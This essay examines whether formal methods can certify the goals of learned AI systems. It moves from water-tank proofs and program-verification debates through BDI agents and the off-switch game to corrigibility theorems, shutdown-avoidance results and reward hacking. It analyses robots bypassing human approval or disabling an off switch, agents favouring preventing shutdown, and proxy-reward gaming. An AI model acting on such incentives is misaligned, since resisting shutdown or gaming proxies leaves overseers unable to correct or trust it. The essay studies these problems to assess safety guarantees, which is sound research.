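# Can formal methods certify the goals of a learned AI system?

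## What a formal proof about a program establishes

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for describing computer systems precisely and proving things about them. Engineers use them on some aircraft and railway software, and the computer scientist Leroy explains in his *Milner award lecture* that they add to the guarantees from testing there and sometimes replace expensive tests. A proof covers every execution that the mathematical description allows, whereas a test shows only what the program did on the inputs somebody tried. Several researchers now want proofs of this kind for advanced AI. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro call for designs that would stay safe even against hostile artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with at least the range of human abilities), and a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI has similar aims.

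To correctly claim a proof that its AI has benign goals, a developer would need a mathematical description of the system and a mathematical statement, either true or false of that description, that amounts to "this system's goals are benign". It would need a valid derivation of the statement from the description. It would also need some reason, from outside mathematics, to think that the machine it runs matches the description.

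### The basic vocabulary

A formal specification is a property written in mathematical language, so a modelled system either satisfies it or does not. Formal verification means proving that a model of a system satisfies a formal specification in every case the model allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes two main ways to do this. Theorem proving involves representing the program as axioms and rules of inference, then deriving the specification from them. Model checking involves representing the program as states and transitions, then using an algorithm to search the states and check whether the property holds.

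A verifier, usually a program, carries out this work. It is sound if it never certifies a system that lacks the property, and complete if it certifies every system that has it. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A proof checker has a narrower task. It takes a proof found by a person or another program and confirms that each step follows by the rules. Using one program to verify another raises the question of what verifies the verifier. The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Arkoudas and Bringsjord, is that a proof checker can be a fairly small program and so is easier to verify than the systems whose proofs it checks.

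Soundness is relative to the specification. Ladkin (2019) points out in *Fetzer* that if a specification is logically equivalent to TRUE, a one-step inference proves that any program meets it. A buyer therefore learns nothing from the word "verified" unless the specification is also given.

The remaining terms concern the systems themselves. A policy is the rule, explicit or not, that maps what a system has observed to what it does. In ordinary software people write the policy down. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from parameters set by training, and not from rules that people wrote; Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, describes the change as one from software whose logic an analyst can trace to a statistical system whose behaviour the analyst can only characterise. An open-ended system is one whose tasks, inputs and actions nobody fixed in advance. An AI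 agent that receives an aim in plain English, breaks it into sub-tasks and chooses its own tools is the obvious case. A goal, finally, is what a system's choices are directed at, and the reason for speaking of goals at all is that they are meant to explain what a system does in new situations as well as old ones. ("Motivation" has the same sense here.)

### A water tank

A simple tank controller illustrates what a proof needs and what it establishes. The tank overflows if its level goes above 10 units. The controller's whole policy is to read the level at each step, open the inlet valve if the level is below 8, and shut it otherwise.

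The model of the surroundings assumes that the tank starts empty and that water comes in whole units. At most 1 unit enters during a step in which the valve is open, and none enters when it is shut. People may draw water off at any time, which lowers the level. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no step can make false. Here the invariant is $L_t \le 8$, where $L_t$ is the level at step $t$.

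- At the start $L_0 = 0$, so the invariant holds.
- Suppose $L_t \le 7$. The valve opens and at most 1 unit enters, so $L_{t+1} \le L_t + 1 \le 8$.
- Suppose $L_t = 8$. The valve is shut, so $L_{t+1} \le L_t = 8$.

By induction, the level is at most 8 at every step, however long the controller runs and however erratically people use the water. Since 8 is less than 10, the tank never overflows. (The bound of 8 depends on water moving in whole units. If it came in fractions, a level of 7.9 could rise to 8.9, and the invariant would have to be "below 9".) A model checker would establish the same result by checking the nine levels from 0 to 8 and finding no transition out of them. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, traces the inductive method of proof to small programs that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved correct in the 1940s, before Robert Floyd gave it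 a general form in 1967.

Suppose a different pipe lets as many as 5 units enter in one step. Starting from an empty tank, inflows of 5 and 2 units raise the level to 7. The controller reads 7 and opens the valve, but another 5 units come in, and the tank floods at a level of 12. The controller's code is unchanged and the old proof still contains no mistake, but it is about a tank with the old pipe. In general, if up to $m$ units can enter per step, the highest level the water can reach is $7 + m$, so this controller is safe exactly when $m$ is 3 or less.

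The theorem therefore relates the controller's program, a model of its environment, and a specification. It also depends on further proof assumptions, meaning everything the proof takes as given: that the sensor reports the true level, the valve shuts on command, the chip executes the code as written, and the rim's height is 10.

The proof does not refer to a goal. The same proof applies to any device that follows the same valve rule, whether a water company installed it to prevent floods or somebody installed it to keep a village short of water.

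### Three claims that sound alike

"We have proved the system safe" can mean different things. It can mean that a component has a property, for example that the controller never signals the valve to open at a reading of 8 or more. This is true with either pipe because it concerns only the controller. A stronger claim is that the behaviour of the whole system stays within a limit, for example that the tank never overflows. Such a limit, once proved, is a behavioural bound. It depends on the environment. With the wider pipe, the tank can overflow even though the claim about the controller is still true. The developer in the opening example makes a third claim, that the system's goals are benign.

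The claim about goals hardly makes sense for a valve controller, but for a general-purpose AI system it may be the claim people care about most. It doesn't follow from the other two, because a system with hostile goals still satisfies a behavioural bound if its surroundings leave it no way to break the bound. The other two don't follow from it either, because a system with excellent goals can still flood the building if it has a false belief about the pipe.

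The bound in the tank proof keeps the floor dry, but a bound covers only the cases in its model, and nobody can list in advance all the situations an open-ended system will meet. A claim about goals would be very valuable because knowing that the system's choices were directed at something benign would give some reason to expect good conduct in situations nobody modelled. But a proof of that claim would have to support conclusions about situations nobody has described, whereas the tank proof relies entirely on the description in its model.

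### The quarrel over program proofs

Computer scientists argued about how much a program proof shows long before anyone thought of proving things about AI goals. In 1969 Tony Hoare, a founder of the field, wrote that programming is an exact science because one can in principle deduce the consequences of running a program from its text. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, thought this view misunderstood mathematics. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, retold it, generalised it and used it, not because a formal derivation exists. Even then mathematicians make mistakes. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis said that nobody will ever read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so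 there is no social process to correct it and no reason to be confident in it.

Proof checkers answer a good deal of this, since a person need not survey 20,000 lines if a small, trusted program has gone through every one. De Millo and colleagues did consider automatic verifiers, and predicted that for real-life programs the message would never read "VERIFIED". That was wrong, as verified operating-system kernels now show. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that when Harry Lewis of Harvard chose the paper for a collection of classics, a colleague of his complained of just such overreach, and on this point the complaint seems fair. Leslie Lamport, commenting on his own *Letter to the Editor* about the paper, credited it with excellent observations but objected that it set a sensible engineering practice with no verification in it against a view of verification that only naive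 enthusiasts held. (He conceded that there were quite a few of them.)

Other parts of the paper hold up better. De Millo and colleagues thought it self-evident that going from an informal requirement to a formal program must involve an informal step. No checker can remove that step, because a checker can run only after somebody has written the specification. In the tank example, a person had to decide that "don't flood the building" means "keep the level at or below 10". De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that a programmer who saw the message "VERIFIED" would know that the program is formally correct, but not how safe or dependable it is, within what limits it works, or what happens beyond them. The wider pipe is one such limit.

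They also had the practical worry that designers who believe a proof tend to leave out redundancy they would otherwise have built in, so that when the system does fail, it fails badly. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verification, wrote that they had made no special provision for handling exceptions because they expected all Euclid programs to be verified.

Nine years later the philosopher James Fetzer made a different argument in *Program verification* (1988). He held that algorithms, as logical structures, are suitable subjects for deductive proof, but that programs, which he regarded as causal models of those structures, are not. A program in his sense acts on a physical computer, and our knowledge of physical things always has an uncertainty that a mathematical proof does not. He concluded that verification as a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance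 is "not even a theoretical possibility". The reaction was furious, and one letter to the journal, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field by supposing that it aimed at an absolute guarantee. Other critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that a physical logic gate is close enough to the corresponding Boolean function for practical purposes, and that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physical science is possible.

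In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise used the name "Fallacy of Identification" for the mistake of confusing a mathematical model with the thing it models. Theorems about a program are theorems about a model. They hold for the machine to the extent that the model fits it, and usually nobody can prove that it fits. Program verification is therefore applied mathematics, no less sound in principle than using geometry to measure a field, and Barwise thought models of computers were better than most. *Program and Code* (Hähnle, 2022) makes a similar distinction, using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the thing that runs.

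So Fetzer was right that verification can't provide certainty, but wrong about its usefulness. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says the argument works only against somebody who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The people who maintain seL4, a fully verified kernel, don't claim that, and they still test things like its timing and whether its interface is the one they intended.

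Barwise also distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which is more troubling for AI. Showing that a program computes a given algorithm requires a good model of the computer. Showing that the system does its real-world job also requires a good model of the environment, including the people in it and their beliefs and desires. Barwise thought that modelling the computer or the solar system was "a piece of cake" by comparison. He added that many so-called bugs are failures to foresee a situation or a use, and involve no error in the program. Brian Cantwell Smith had been more pessimistic in 1985. He asked whether we could all sleep more easily if every critical system came with a correctness proof. As Ladkin recounts, he answered no, because builders first form a model of their problem and then write the program in terms of that model.

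The mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain that Barwise had quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the actual surroundings or a mathematical model of them, so the sentence would still be ambiguous with those words restored.

### From secure to friendly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, applied these lessons to AI early. Its *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) begins with cryptography, where "provably secure" had become a selling point. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption scheme would require factoring a large number. The proof was conditional, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It also didn't cover attackers who could trick a user into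 decrypting a chosen message, and Ron Rivest soon noticed that they could break the scheme much more easily. Security proofs usually ignore attacks that exploit the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off. Proofs can also contain unnoticed errors, which is how a digital signature scheme published in 2007 with a four-page security proof came to be broken two years later.

MIRI used such cases to give two reasons why no system can be provably secure, safe or "friendly" (its word for AI that is good for humanity) in the strongest sense. We can never be certain that the formal specification captures everything we care about or that the proof is free of error. The tank example suggests treating false assumptions about the physical world as a separate, third source of doubt. The specification was right and the proof was valid, but the flood happened because an assumption about the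 pipe was false.

Of MIRI's two doubts, the one about the specification is more serious. Better checkers can reduce the risk of an error in a proof more or less indefinitely, but they don't make the specification any more likely to be right. MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security or safety, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy, which humans are notoriously bad at. It still favoured proofs, saying that "If we prove it correct, it might work" and that without a proof it definitely won't. The first claim is consistent with everything above. The post gives no argument for the second, which needs one because people rely on a great deal of software that nobody has proved correct.

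MIRI's notes suggest that when Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, spoke of proof in this context, he probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure rather than its behaviour in the physical world. Such proofs would give more confidence in the AI's friendliness without guaranteeing it. In a 2005 message, he had explained that proof is appealing because a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the axioms are consistent. MIRI did not expect anyone to verify an entire AGI. It mentioned the possibility of an agent built in layers, in which only the top layer, which controls the rest, would have a design that permits formal proof.

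## Designed agents whose intentions can be verified

Engineers have built systems on roughly the layered plan that MIRI mentioned and have proved properties of what those systems intend to do, so at least some machines' goals can be verified. The systems are belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store their beliefs (the information they have), desires (their long-term aims, which programmers usually call goals) and intentions (the aims they are currently acting on) as explicit data. In an unmanned aircraft, for example, an autopilot does the flying, and a BDI agent above it makes the decisions when the destination changes or something breaks.

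A BDI program consists largely of rules for choosing plans. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives the example of an agent with the goal "eat". If it believes that it has money and no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and adds to its beliefs that it has eaten. Each goal and belief is an entry in a list, not something an onlooker reads into the agent's behaviour, and the interpreter that runs the program searches these lists to choose which rule to apply.

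This lets people write formal properties about motives. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use a model checker whose specification language has operators for what the agent believes, intends and does. One property they discuss is

$$\mathbf{B}(\varphi \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{bad}) \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{I}\varphi$$

where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes", $\Diamond$ means "at some future moment" and $\mathbf{I}$ means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving $\varphi$ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend $\varphi$. With "somebody comes to harm" in place of *bad*, this becomes the statement that the agent never adopts a plan it believes will harm someone. The checker runs the agent's own program through every possible execution, trying every combination of perceptions that could reach it. Engineers still use the method: *An Abstract Architecture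 for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it partly because the checker examines the same code that the agent will run in operation.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe moving from proving that nothing bad ever happens to proving that the agent never believes that something bad happens. Nobody has a perfect model of the real world, so they prove properties of the agent's choices and leave the effects to other kinds of analysis. The method also separates deliberate harm from accidental harm. Regulators certifying an aircraft usually assume that the pilot means well, but they can check the intentions of a BDI agent.

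The formula's weakness is that an agent that never forms beliefs about harm satisfies it trivially, much as every program meets a specification equivalent to TRUE. A certifier also has to know whether the agent's beliefs are accurate, which Fisher, Dennis and Webster treat as a separate task.

A failed check can also be useful. Researchers tried to prove that, under suitable conditions, a satellite would always eventually return to its path after a broken fuel line had knocked it off. The proof failed and exposed several bugs. In one, a request to move elsewhere arrived during the recovery, and the satellite tried to go to two places at once.

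### An aircraft that ranks its options

The same group later verified an agent with an ethical policy. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft and normally follows plans that obey the Rules of the Air. When it has no such plans left, it requests more from a planner, and each new plan comes with a list of the ethical concerns it might violate. The agent picks the plan with the least serious violations, according to a fixed ranking of the concerns.

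In the scenario they checked, another aircraft approaches head-on and the prescribed right turn hasn't worked. Breaking the turn-right rule or the 500-feet rule has rank 2, hitting something on the ground has rank 3, and hitting an aircraft has rank 4, the worst. The planner offers three options. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule, a return to base risks hitting an aircraft, and an emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft, hitting something on the ground and breaking the 500-feet rule. The agent turns left. When the other aircraft matches the turn, the agent heads back to base, because landing carries the same worst risk plus two others.

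The team set out to prove that whenever the agent's chosen plan violates a concern, every other plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as serious. They wrote this as four formulas, one for each concern, and let the intruder appear or disappear at any point. The checker proved each formula in 21 to 25 seconds, exploring 54 states. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues describe the general result in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016) as a proof that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

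That proof covers why the agent acts as it does, but it takes as given the ranking and the lists of concerns from the planner, which was a hard-coded stand-in in these experiments. A discrepancy in the conference paper shows how much depends on the ranking. In another scenario, which the team did not report verifying, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or carry straight on towards a manned aircraft. The text gives damage to the drone rank 1 and a collision with the manned aircraft rank 4, so the agent turns left. The code for this scenario lists the four ranks in reverse order, presumably by mistake. With those ranks, the agent would carry straight on towards the manned aircraft, and a checker would confirm that it had chosen the most ethical plan according to its policy.

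Errors in an ethical policy can be hard to spot, even for the people who wrote it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home they programmed with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. They gave the occupants' safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. In a fire at night, people needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to the evacuation. Because the lights also counted as a very slightly bad consequence, the rule forbade the evacuation. The developers hadn't foreseen this, although they had written the rules themselves, and at first they couldn't agree on how to fix it. They therefore don't think it is enough for the people affected to read and approve an ethical policy.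 They also check scenarios where the right answer is clear, such as whether the house always evacuates in a fire.

### The off-switch game

Theorists have also proved results about the goals of ideal agents that nobody has built. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human would value some action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

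Suppose the action is worth +10 or −8 to the human, with equal chance, and only the human knows which.

- Acting at once is worth $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(-8) = 1$ on average.
- Waiting is worth $\tfrac12(10) + \tfrac12(0) = 5$ if the human never errs, since the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

So the robot waits for the human's decision. The general theorem is that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad, because the robot learns which from the human's decision.

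Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $q$ in either case. Waiting is worth

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 10(1-q) + \tfrac12 \cdot (-8)q = 5 - 9q,$$

which is more than 1 only if $q$ is below 4/9. If the human decides by tossing a coin, waiting is worth 0.5 and the robot does better to go ahead without permission. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 is even less patient. Acting gives it 10 and waiting gives it $10(1-q)$, so any error rate above zero is enough to make it bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think this is always a fault. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

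A designer might respond by making the robot extremely uncertain, but *The Off-Switch Game* shows that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants makes the robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The paper also acknowledges that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. With another source, the robot might do best to disable the switch, gather the information it needs, and then decide. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, later solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, so the result doesn't depend on the convenient distributions in the original paper.

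Stuart Russell, one of the original authors, uses the phrase "provably beneficial" for AI designed this way, which aims to satisfy human preferences but is initially uncertain what they are. The game only partly supports the phrase, because a robot with exactly the goal its designer wanted can still harm the human if its beliefs are wrong. A robot that wrongly believes $q$ is one half will bypass a human who never errs, and the human loses 4 units on average.

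### Theorems about accepting correction

An agent is called corrigible if it accepts correction. Nate Soares and colleagues gave the standard list of conditions in 2015: the agent shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing its shutdown button, does not try to get the button pressed, builds only successors that are also corrigible, and otherwise does its task.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, designs an agent that maximises a weighted sum of five scores: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Waiting for approval earns +1 on the deference score, while acting without approval or switching itself off earns −1. Waiting therefore adds $2\alpha_1$ more to the sum through deference, where $\alpha_1$ is the weight on that score. Nayebi assumes $\alpha_1$ is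 large enough for this to outweigh anything the agent could gain on truthfulness, side effects and the task by not waiting. He concludes that, in a game with one round, every agent that maximises the sum waits, leaves the switch alone, sends only true messages, avoids irreversible steps, and does its task as well as it can within those limits.

This agent waits because waiting scores points, so the human's error rate doesn't matter the way it did in the off-switch game. For the same reason, its waiting doesn't show that it will benefit the human. Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to the human implies the other. To guarantee benefit, Nayebi also assumes that the human always presses the switch when the action looks worse than shutdown, and that immediate shutdown does no harm on average.

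A further theorem covers games with many rounds and agents that have learned the scores from data. It gives an upper limit on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step. Its premises are demanding, because any agents that the first one creates must inherit the same five scores, and the agent's planning must be close to optimal. The abstract describes the learned scores as accurate to within a mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history. A network can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a few rare situations that may be the important ones.

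The theorem also turns out to cover only very short-sighted agents. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor (how much a reward one round later counts compared with the same reward now) and $B_{\max}$ is at least the sum of the first four weights. One of the margins is smaller than the fourth weight, $\alpha_4$. The first three weights are all larger than $\alpha_4$, so $B_{\max}$ is more than $4\alpha_4$. Hence

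$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \gamma < \tfrac19.$$

An agent with $\gamma$ below 1/9 values a reward two rounds away at less than an eightieth of the same reward now. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but the inequality holds for any choice of weights. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor $1 + \gamma^{-1} + \dots + \gamma^{-(T-1)}$ for a game of $T$ rounds, which exceeds 400 million at ten rounds when $\gamma$ is below 1/9. The theorem doesn't cover machines that plan ahead, which are the main concern of people who worry about machines resisting shutdown.

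An earlier construction has a different restriction. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, adds a safety layer to a utility-maximising agent and proves the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", roughly those without forces strong enough to break it.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a result that points the other way. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets it out, Thornley makes six assumptions about an agent that can influence whether somebody presses its shutdown button:

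- Its preferences do not depend on which options are on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers higher chances of the things it prefers.
- It does not care about shifts of probability between prospects it is indifferent between.
- It plans by reasoning backwards from the final choice.
- It does not care whether anyone has manipulated the button, only about the prospects that result.

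The agent therefore acts on its preferences between the resulting prospects. If it thinks it can achieve more by continuing to run, as many agents plausibly would, it will favour preventing the shutdown. None of the assumptions involves self-preservation or malice. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time.

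### The explicit-goal condition

All these proofs require a known object that represents the goal, such as a list of intentions or a utility formula, and a decision procedure that reads that object when the agent chooses. In a BDI agent, the interpreter reads it. The theorems meet the requirement by definition, because they define the agent as whatever maximises the formula.

The decision procedure must read the object. If a programmer added the line "goal: protect people" to the tank controller, the valve would still open below 8, because nothing in the program uses the line. A chatbot's network does take a written instruction as input, but nobody has proved that its choices are directed at what the instruction describes.

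Training on a reward does not put a goal of this kind into a network. A separate program or model normally computes the reward by scoring what the network does. The training algorithm uses the scores to adjust the network's parameters so that high-scoring actions become more likely. After training, the developer can deploy the network without the scoring program.

A network with one parameter, $\theta$, shows this. Suppose it waits for approval with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and otherwise acts. If waiting earns a reward $r_w$ and acting earns $r_a$, a standard training rule changes $\theta$, on average, in proportion to $p(1-p)(r_w - r_a)$. Rewards of 1 for waiting and 0 for acting therefore have the same average effect as rewards of 7 and 6. A reward of 1 per unit of electricity saved also has this effect if acting uses one more unit than waiting. Training might stop at $\theta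 = 5$, where the network waits more than 99% of the time, but that value doesn't show whether the developer was rewarding it for waiting for approval or for saving electricity.

A large network might form an internal representation of an objective during training and use it to choose actions. But the training procedure doesn't guarantee this or reveal where such a representation would be, so a certifier would need a proof about the network's internals. Designs that mix learning with explicit structure are easier to verify. Dennis and Fisher note that if a system learns its ethics as a set of explicit rules, existing techniques apply to those rules, whereas formally verifying ethics learned purely from data may not currently be possible.

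Assuming that the trained network maximises some reward or other doesn't help much. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) includes a theorem about an agent in a new situation from which it cannot reach any state it met in training. For any assignment of rewards that makes shutting down the agent's best choice there, the reward for being shut down can be swapped with the reward for another state that the agent could keep returning to. Shutting down is then no longer the best choice, but every training reward is unchanged because neither state came up in training.

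A theorem about an ideal agent applies to a particular network only if the network maximises the formula in question, or comes within a stated distance of doing so, in every situation the theorem covers. Watching the network wait for approval ten thousand times doesn't establish this, because many policies that don't maximise the formula would also have waited. If the developer could prove directly that the network always waits, that would be a behavioural bound, obtained without the theorem. Nayebi describes what remains as the ordinary machine-learning problem of getting enough data and generalising from it. That may be the right way to think about the engineering, but a good score on test data doesn't provide the limit on error in every history that the theorem requires.

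## Writing "aligned" as a formal property

A certifier who could prove any true statement about a trained network, however large, would still have to choose which statement to prove. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the general form of that statement for the family of proposals it describes. A safety specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each pair of a policy $\pi$ and a world model $m$. A verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range.

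A goal is not one of the inputs, so two networks with the same policy get the same number whatever goes on inside them. This matters because $\psi$ depends only on what the policy leads to in $m$, so, like the water-tank proof, it doesn't cover situations that the model leaves out. If $\psi$ covered every possible sequence of observations, as $\pi$ does, the goal wouldn't matter, since two systems that would act identically in all of them are equally safe.

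### Forbidden outcomes and good rewards

The simplest candidate limits the chance of a disaster:

$$\Pr\nolimits_m^{\pi}(\text{reach } B \text{ within } T \text{ steps}) \le \delta$$

Here $B$ is a set of forbidden states. For the water tank, $B$ contains every state with a level above 10, and $\delta$ is 0. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a world model to contain several rival probability distributions, and the limit must then hold under each of them.

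This formula suits disasters that somebody can describe in advance, but it gives no protection against those missing from $B$. Even a familiar disaster can be hard to describe. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, so $m$ would have to be very detailed. A certifier could instead forbid advice that the chatbot *believes* to be harmful, which is roughly what engineers do with BDI agents, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black-box network. A logical formula that uses a trained network to recognise the bad states is easier to write, but the proof then applies to the states the network labels as bad, even where those labels are wrong.

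Whether $\delta$ is small enough depends on how many tasks the system does. If $\delta$ is one in a million per task and a company's system does ten million tasks a day, the certificate permits an average of ten disasters a day.

A more ambitious candidate requires the system to do nearly as well as possible by human standards. Let $R$ be the true human reward, a function that scores what happens by how much people value it, and let $J(\pi, R)$ be the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average. If $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy, the requirement is

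$$J(\pi^*, R) - J(\pi, R) \le \varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the system's regret. A regret bound covers everything people care about, provided that a reward function can represent it, but it limits only the average over outcomes. Suppose a perfect result scores 1, a disaster scores 0, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. A system that is always slightly imperfect can satisfy the bound, and so can one that is perfect 999 times in a thousand and causes a disaster once. Scoring the disaster at minus one million would lower its permitted probability to about one in a billion, so somebody has to choose a score for each disaster that reflects how bad it is.

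A regret bound, like any bound on behaviour, doesn't establish a system's motives. The larger difficulty is that nobody has written down $R$. Dalrymple and colleagues describe attempts to learn it from data, but most kinds of data don't determine it uniquely. The certifier will have to use a proxy for $R$.

### When the proxy is slightly wrong

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a proxy as unhackable if increasing the average proxy reward can never decrease the average true reward. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose an assistant can respond to a request with an accurate report, a vague report or nothing.

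| | Accurate report | Vague report | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 10 | 8 | 0 |

The proxy puts the three responses in the right order, but it can still misrank policies. A policy that tosses a coin between an accurate report and nothing averages 5 on both measures. One that always writes a vague report earns 8 on the proxy but has a true reward of 2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 3 and lowers the true reward by 3.

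The theorem generalises this. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it, it applies in any environment (with a given discount factor) and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this means that the set contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it by a small enough change in probabilities. The set of all policies that choose at random with some probabilities meets this condition. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy the same score, then they rank all the policies in the same order. (The abstract of the original paper has a shorter version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant. That omits the case of identical rankings.)

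A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of rewards, where the weights are how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two reward functions rank policies differently and neither is constant, then within any open set of policies, some small shift in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

The situation is better when the set of policies is finite, for example when a developer is choosing between ten finished models. A second theorem, which *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives in corrected form, guarantees that a non-constant, unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists, as long as the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on a single line. If the assistant must pick one of its three responses and stick to it, a proxy that gives 1 to accurate reports and 0 to everything else is one such proxy. But the theorem doesn't help anyone find such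 a proxy unless they already know a good deal about the true reward. The same paper proves a similar impossibility result for errors in a world model, but finds no counterpart there to the guarantee for finite sets.

These results are less alarming than they may seem, because optimising a hackable proxy may still produce the right policy. In the table, the policy with the highest proxy reward is to write accurate reports every time, which is also what people want. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore uses a looser definition, in which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some base policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out hacking in this looser sense for the reward functions its repair method produces. This guarantee is useful if the base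 policy is acceptable, but a policy that does no worse than the base policy can still be far from aligned.

An approximate proxy can even support a regret bound. If the proxy and the true reward differ by at most $\eta$ for every policy, a system with regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the proxy has a true regret of at most $\varepsilon + 2\eta$, because the proxy can overstate the system's reward by $\eta$ and understate the best policy's reward by $\eta$. In the table, $\eta$ is 6, which makes the bound useless. To get a small $\eta$, the certifier needs a proxy that is accurate for every policy, including policies that lead to situations nobody has rated. Nayebi's theorem on corrigible agents had the same difficulty.

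Leaving something out of the proxy can be much worse. Dalrymple and colleagues cite several formal studies of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. In the model from one of these, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), resources are limited and a human values several attributes of the world, at least one of which the proxy omits. The paper gives conditions under which optimising the proxy indefinitely makes the human's overall utility arbitrarily low.

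For example, suppose an assistant has 10 hours to divide between accuracy ($a$ hours) and presentation ($p$ hours). The reader's utility is $\ln a + \ln p$, but the proxy rewards only presentation.

| Hours on presentation | Hours on accuracy | Reader's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The proxy increases in every row of the table. The reader gains at first, then loses, and the loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches 10. This depends on the two attributes competing for the same hours and on there being no limit to how bad an inaccurate report can be. If there were such a limit, the damage would be bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that letting the human revise the proxy over time can help, but a certifier who must approve a fixed specification before deployment can't rely on that.

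### Harm

A certifier might give up on stating what people want and state only that the system must not harm them. That requires a definition of harm, which philosophers have had great trouble finding. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer one based on causal models, which are sets of equations that describe how some variables determine others. Their models also include a utility $u$ for each outcome and a default utility $d$, which represents what the person could normally expect. An action harms a person if it leads to an outcome $o$ such that

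1. $u(o) < d$, and
2. for some alternative action and some better outcome $o'$, taking the actual action rather than the alternative caused $o$ rather than $o'$.

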